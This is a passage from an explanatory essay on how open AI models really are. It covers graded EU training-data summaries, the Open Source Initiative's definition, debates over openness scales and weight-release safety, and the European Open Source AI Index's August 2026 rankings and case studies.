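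In March an EU official likewise told Bertuzzi that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated (*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The situation changed considerably over the following months. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that applies the same method, lists 80 summaries, and the lab has graded 64 of them. The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary, but the lab could not find one for any of them. A selection of the grades follows.

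| Model (provider) | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral AI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
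| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The large companies probably published their summaries because enforcement was approaching, as the duty alone had produced so few in its first five months. The AI Office is now investigating whether the companies' summaries comply. The grades cannot be used to determine compliance. They are also weak evidence of accuracy, because outsiders cannot compare most summaries with the data itself.

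Meta's Muse Glimmer has an approved open source licence, and Muse Spark's weights were not public when Meta launched it, yet the summaries for both received the same grades. In this case, at least, outsiders could not have predicted from the licence how well Meta would describe its data.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

While the EU was writing its rules, the Open Source Initiative developed the Open Source AI Definition with more than 100 participants from 27 countries. Its board approved the definition in October 2024. The definition starts from the freedoms that open source software gives its users. According to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), to meet the definition a developer must release the weights, the training code and the code used to create the dataset. The AI Act requires considerably less for its exemption.

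The developer need not release the training data, however. If it cannot share the data, it must provide "data information" that would let others reproduce the dataset. According to *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, the developer must fully describe all the data, including where it came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all datasets that are public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them.

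The Initiative gives several legal reasons for this compromise. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have the records published. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works but gives the developer no right to redistribute them. The rules also differ between countries, so a dataset that is legal to share in one may be illegal to share in another. And if the definition required all the data to be shareable, a single protected image in a huge dataset could disqualify every model trained on that dataset from being open source.

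Copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty still hold back publicly funded European groups that are building open language models, according to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026).

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse regard full disclosure of data as a key to meaningful openness, because auditors, scientists and users who may face legal liability all need to know what a model was trained on. A post summarising their study in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* warned that a definition vague about data "risks being toothless". But the Initiative's legal reasons for not requiring data apply mostly to redistributing it and much less to describing it. In their survey, the researchers also gave credit for good descriptions. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and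 much of their disagreement is over how thorough a description has to be.

Dingemanse pressed this point in 2025, in a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. He posted as "Mark" and referred to the 2024 study as his own work. He complained that the Initiative had watered down its definition by requiring only data information, and that this made it easier for developers to comply in bad faith.

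Jordan Maris, the Initiative's EU policy analyst, replied that describing a dataset properly takes so much work that releasing it is almost always easier. He knew of no system that met the definition while withholding its dataset, but was willing to discuss any that appeared. Maris had created the Act's open source exemption in an earlier job with the EU. In his account, the only other workable definition lawmakers had heard came from a large technology company that equated open source with open weights, and waiting for a perfect definition would have let that one win.

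Dingemanse answered that the categories of private data and data available for a fee still left developers many ways to comply in bad faith. Dingemanse also thought Maris's phrase "adequately detailed description" of the data was as vague as the Act's "sufficiently detailed summary".

Soofi S may be the kind of case Maris had in mind. Its makers call it open source and promise the weights, training code and a token count for every data source, but for commercially licensed text they provide only aggregate statistics and the exact share of the training mixture. Outsiders will learn far more about this model than about a typical weights-only release, but they will not be able to rebuild the whole dataset from what the consortium publishes. Whether the model meets the definition depends on how strictly the Initiative reads its requirement for a complete description.

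### A threshold or a scale

The Initiative treats open source as a "binary gate threshold". The Linux and BSD families of operating systems have quite different licences, but both count as open source because they pass the same minimum test. The main advantage is clarity. A government that exempts open source developers from a duty must be able to say who qualifies, and a company that falls short cannot claim to be partly open source.

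Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a single yes-or-no label hides important differences. Open Future took a middle position and thought a tiered standard would have been the easiest way to resolve the dispute over data. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework already had three tiers, which differ partly in whether developers must share their data. Open Future also suggested reserving the term "open source" for systems with open data and finding another name for the rest.

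Recent releases support the view that openness in one part of a system is a poor guide to openness in another. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative praised IBM's Granite models and DeepSeek R1 for releasing more of their training code and infrastructure. The AI Accountability Lab has since found no training-data summary for any of four newer Granite models, and gave DeepSeek-V4 one of its lowest grades. A single label would hide these differences. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) likewise describes open source as "a multi-layer stack, not just a license", although its layers include teams, governance and product strategy as well as technology.

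Regulators would still need a threshold if openness were measured on a scale, because a company either has a legal duty or does not. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept this and suggest that regulators could set a cutoff on an openness score. Lobbyists would then argue over the cutoff and the score's weighting instead of the licence. The two researchers also object that a single criterion gives lobbyists a single target, but this applies better to a licence test than to the Open Source Initiative's definition, which checks model weights, code and data information separately. However, the definition cannot give developers credit for improving unless they pass, or a reason to go further once they have.

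### Safety and the release of weights

The objection that open models are dangerous is mainly about the weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot take them back, see how they are used or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. Open Future noted in 2024 that much of the policy debate had focused on this "uncontrolled spread", before attention turned to open models as a check on concentrated power. The AI Office's power to recall a model only partly helps, since a recall can stop a company from distributing the model in the EU but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

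Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat the safety argument mostly as a pretext, and add that companies avoid possible legal trouble by keeping their training data secret. They argue that open data makes systems safer because outsiders can audit it, though they accept that experts should first examine some datasets in private.

The two arguments are largely about different components. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, which is a reason to be careful about releasing them, but it does not justify hiding where the training text came from. A developer worried about misuse could keep the weights private and publish a detailed account of the data. Companies that release only weights do the reverse. They give up control of the model and withhold information that would help outsiders find its faults.

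Better disclosure would not make it safe to release the weights of a very capable model. Auditors might discover a danger only after thousands of people had downloaded the model. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce such dangers, but it does not forbid them to publish the weights.

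## The European Open Source AI Index, 2025–2026

In February 2025, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced their 2023 tracker with the European Open Source AI Index. The tracker had grown to more than 50 models in a single table. According to *Introducing the European Open Source AI Index* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025), most people have narrower questions, such as which model suits a classroom or which developers publish both source code and scientific papers. On the new site, readers can search and filter the entries, compare systems side by side, read short guides and download all the scores. The index covers image, code, video and audio systems as well as text.

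Radboud University's Centre of Language and Speech Technology hosts the index. According to the index, a small team of academics and community members maintains it. Besides the two founders, the team includes Nityaa Kalra and Dick Blankvoort, a Radboud student who wrote or co-wrote several of the index's posts and guides. The university's Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council support the project.

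### How the team rates a system

The team includes an instruction-tuned system if its maker calls it "open" or "open source", and generally rates the largest model of the newest version. An entry's rank can therefore change when a developer releases a different model under the same name. The Finnish model Poro was fourth in July 2025, when its makers used a base model of their own. By August 2026 they had switched to one derived from Meta's Llama, and Poro had fallen to 25th.

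Each system has its own file in a public database on the code-sharing site GitHub. As in 2024, outsiders can propose entries for the team to review. The European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines* require each proposal to cover all the features. Insiders seem to do most of the work, although the index describes itself as community-driven. Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a catalogue page for the repository, lists proposed changes only from Dingemanse, Blankvoort and Liesenfeld, although several other people had raised issues.

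The launch post mentions 15 features, while the database guidelines and the About page list 14, as in the 2024 study. By April 2026 the team had cut the list to 12 by dropping the software package and the API. Neither feature helped outsiders find out how a developer had made a model, so the cut brings the score closer to what the researchers care about.

The team also rewrote two criteria from 2024. An open rating for weights now depends only on whether people can get them, so developers no longer lose points there for hiding the training procedure. The licence criterion now accepts only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, whereas in 2024 it also accepted Responsible AI licences. A fully open rating on this criterion requires approved licences for the data and training code too.

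The architecture criterion is still unclear. It covers the hardware used for training, but in the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, the raters cite a description of the model's design. For Mistral's largest model, they report finding no information on hardware.

In April 2025, *Introducing Performance Classes in the OS AI Index* added three performance classes to the index (Kalra, 2025). "Latest" is a small selection of top models, chosen using several popular benchmarks. "Full" covers other capable general-purpose models, and "Limited" covers older systems and small ones built for a narrow task. Readers can filter systems by class, and the classes do not change the openness ratings. The filter is useful because the most open system may be too weak for a reader's task.

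### The ranking of August 2026

On its homepage, the European Open Source AI Index describes its list of text models as "ranked by openness", and the full database is ordered the same way. The version of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries but shows no scores or place numbers, so the places below come from counting down the list.

| Place | System | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
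| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience |
| 4 | OLMo | Allen Institute for AI |
| 17 | MobileLLM | Meta |
| 20 | Whisper | OpenAI |
| 23 | Teuken | OpenGPT-X |
| 47 | Phi | Microsoft |
| 50 | Baguettotron | Pleias |
| 61 | GPT OSS | OpenAI |
| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| 74 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

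Small differences in rank on the European Open Source AI Index mean little. Many stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests ties. Mistral Large 3 is in one such stretch of 12 names, so its rank could be anywhere from 90th to 101st.

The top four systems all come from universities, research collaborations or non-profit institutes. Among large companies, Meta has two systems in the top 20, a speech recogniser and the small language model MobileLLM, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is 20th. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT OSS rank far lower. The companies may disclose more about systems that matter less to their business, though the ratings cannot show their motives.

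GPT OSS also shows how one document can count several times. In the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry, the raters cite OpenAI's model card as evidence in the fields for architecture, preprint and model card. They link to the same download for base and tuned weights, though they name no base model. The fields for training data and code are empty. OpenAI's lead over Mistral may therefore be partly due to one well-written model card.

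The index covers only a selection of models. Blankvoort's *Assessing the Representativeness of the OSAI Index* (2025) compared it with models on the hosting site Hugging Face and two other platforms. About 28 per cent of the model families the team had logged were in the index. Blankvoort considered the index fairly representative, although he found Meta slightly overrepresented and image models probably underrepresented. He could not say how complete its coverage of Europe was. New releases also take time to appear, and the August list did not include Muse Glimmer, which Meta had released that month.

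### What counts as open data

In July, Blankvoort's *Assessing data transparency* (2026) set out the policy the team uses to rate training data. The team judges base model data and tuning data separately because developers often publish only the tuning data. A developer who starts from a model that someone else has tuned must also account for the earlier tuning data. The makers of Skywork-OR1, for example, started from a model that DeepSeek had tuned, so they would need to account for DeepSeek's data as well as their own.

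Blankvoort distinguishes four kinds of disclosure, each of which serves a different purpose.

| Disclosure | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|
| List of data sources | Checking rights |
| Exact mixture of the data | Theoretical evaluation |
| Filtering method | Replication |
| Full dataset | Open source development |

Any one of the four is enough, so a model would pass if its developer listed all its sources, including a public web crawl and an archive of court rulings, but published nothing else about the data. As with the EU's training-data summaries, the list would help a newspaper more than a researcher looking for a particular exam in the training data, because the developer might have filtered out the page containing it. Another team retraining the model would have to guess the proportions of the sources and write its own filters.

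Read literally, the policy would even allow a developer to pass by publishing its filtering method without naming any source. This conflicts with the written criteria in the database, which reserve an open rating for models whose data sources are all open to inspection or shared. The policy is also more lenient than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Dingemanse had criticised as watered down. A pass in the index improves only one of 12 ratings, while a pass under the definition earns the label "open source". Still, a reader who filters the index for open data could easily expect more than the rating requires. Blankvoort advises anyone who relies on it to check the data themselves, and warns that datasets under an open licence may still contain copyrighted material.

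### DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken

The index team also publishes case studies of individual systems. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was attracting worldwide attention as an open source model, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) assessed its openness in *How Open is DeepSeek?* They found that the company had released the weights and described its methods in fairly detailed reports. But it had not disclosed the data for the base model or the tuning data, and it had released too little code for anyone to repeat the training. They concluded that R1 was "at best 'open weights'" and somewhat more open than Llama.

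They doubted that the licence on the weights was open source. DeepSeek had a better case on this point than the post suggests. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* quoted the company's statement that R1 was "now MIT licensed", and MIT is an approved open source licence. By December the index entry mentioned both this claim and the base model's separate licence. It also reported that the raters had found no peer-reviewed paper, although Nature had published one on R1 in September.

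Teuken is a language model for the 24 official languages of the European Union. The consortium that developed it, OpenGPT-X, received around €15 million from the German government. Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes that led the project, presented Teuken in *Multilingual and Open Source* as an open source model that companies could use commercially. Blankvoort examined this claim with Jenia Jitsev, of LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre.

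In *OpenGPT-X*, Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) describe trying to trace the base model's data. Part of it came from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, and the rest from an unpublished collection that the consortium had assembled. When they followed the collection's list of sources, they found a missing page, material that required a University of Zürich account, and a search query with a single result. German court decisions appeared twice, with different word counts. The consortium had also reduced the share of English text and increased that of other languages without explaining how. Blankvoort and Jitsev could not find the training code either.

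OpenGPT-X offered research and commercial versions of Teuken, and said it had left data with restrictive licences out of the commercial one. Outsiders could not confirm this without the data, and that matters to any company worried about its legal position. The tuning data was much better documented, with working links to open datasets.

After an exchange with the index team, Teuken's makers responded to the criticism by publishing a training script and a new version of their preprint with more detail on the data. The team added a note in August 2025 and updated the entry. Teuken was 25th in July 2025, two places below DeepSeek V3. In August 2026 it was 23rd, about 50 places above DeepSeek V3.2. The team had changed the list of features in the meantime, so the disclosures probably explain only part of the gap. But the case shows that a detailed public assessment can prompt a developer to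 release more.

### Lumo and Mistral 3

Proton, a European company known for private email, launched its AI assistant Lumo in July 2025 and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) found no published weights, training data or technical documentation, and no indication of which models Lumo used. He called Lumo the least open "open" assistant the index had ever included.

Proton replied that Lumo was a service, not a model, and that its privacy policy listed the open models it used, including OLMo. The list also included models from Mistral and one based on Qwen. In an update to the post on 1 September, Dingemanse argued that Lumo could be no more open than the least open of these models. Proton had not published the instructions it gives the models or its method for choosing which one answers a question. He could find open code only for the mobile and web apps.

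Open app code helps privacy somewhat because users can check what the app sends to Proton, but it does not let them check what happens on the company's servers. Dingemanse is right that it does not make the whole assistant open source. But Proton's reply raises a fair question about the ranking, since the index was designed for models and several models that Lumo uses have public weights. Dingemanse accepted that Lumo might not be enough of a unified system to belong in the index, but it was still listed there a year later, in last place.

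Liesenfeld (2025) wrote the post *Mistral 3* on the day Mistral released the models in December 2025. He acknowledged that they fill a gap, as Europe had few high-performance models, and that they help organisations keep their data local. But Mistral had withheld the training data, and he accused it of open-washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open source". He argued that such releases draw attention away from smaller, more open projects such as Apertus. He also pointed out that Mistral had recently signed a letter from the Open Source Initiative championing open data.

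The charge is only partly fair. Mistral AI labelled the largest model "open-weight" on its launch page, *Mistral 3*, as the researchers recommend. It was less careful on a help page quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, where it writes about its "Open-Source models" and explains in the same passage that it does not communicate about its training datasets. Liesenfeld also goes too far when he writes that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. Outsiders can still test a model on new problems.

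In the European Open Source AI Index's April 2026 entry for *Mistral Large 3*, the raters report no information on either kind of training data, no training code and no preprint. The model card link leads to a different company's model, a small mistake that matters because the method depends on links that readers can follow. The entry may also be out of date on training data, because the AI Accountability Lab has since graded a training-data summary for the model.

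### Classes, scores and grades

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework measures openness differently. It sorts models into three classes, and a model must meet every requirement of a class to enter it. The lowest class requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation, including a technical report and a description of the data. The middle class adds code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data itself. Mistral Large 3 earns credit in the European index for its weights and its Apache 2.0 licence, but if Mistral has published neither a technical report nor a description of the data, the model would not reach even the framework's lowest class.

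Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has an Openness Index that awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a 100-point scale. As in the European index, a developer can partly make up for secrecy in one area with openness in another.

Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues created MusGO, which adapts the 2023 framework to systems that generate music. They surveyed specialists in music technology and divided the features into essential and desirable ones. According to Kalra and Dingemanse (2025), the specialists considered code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a software package, the two features the European index later dropped. The index's team also used the work on MusGO to double the number of audio models the index covers.

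The same model can get very different ratings on different measures. The AI Accountability Lab gave top grades to the French company Pleias's training-data summary for Baguettotron and very low grades to Microsoft's summary for Phi-4. In the European index the two models are almost level, with Phi three places ahead. The lab grades one document about data, while the index adds up ratings for 12 features, most of which concern weights, code, papers and licensing. The lab's grades are therefore more useful to a reader worried about copyright, while one who wants to build on a model needs the index's separate ratings.

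Classes make it clear to developers what to release next. A company that wants to move up a class has to publish whatever is missing, however inconvenient. With a score, it can choose the easiest points and leave its data closed. The index's makers could reply that developers can see from the individual ratings exactly what is missing, and that a score rewards progress too small to change a class. They are also considering different weights for different fields, as MusGO's specialists did. The index could combine both approaches by requiring a few essential features for the upper part of the ranking, though somebody would have to decide which features are essential.

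A more basic objection is that publishing components does not give anyone else a say in how a model develops. A company could release every file and still decide alone what to train, whose language to include and when to stop supporting the model. Few others could afford to retrain it, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld acknowledge in their launch post that only a handful of large companies have the computing power to do so. BigScience developed BLOOM as an international collaboration, but the index has no feature that counts this in its favor.

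The team could answer that outsiders can follow a link to check whether a dataset is public, but would struggle to verify who really influenced a decision. People also need the data and code before they can take part. In his post on Mistral, Liesenfeld argues that Europe needs large amounts of training-ready data more than it needs further open-weight models. Such data would help smaller developers build their own models, but they would still need computing power.
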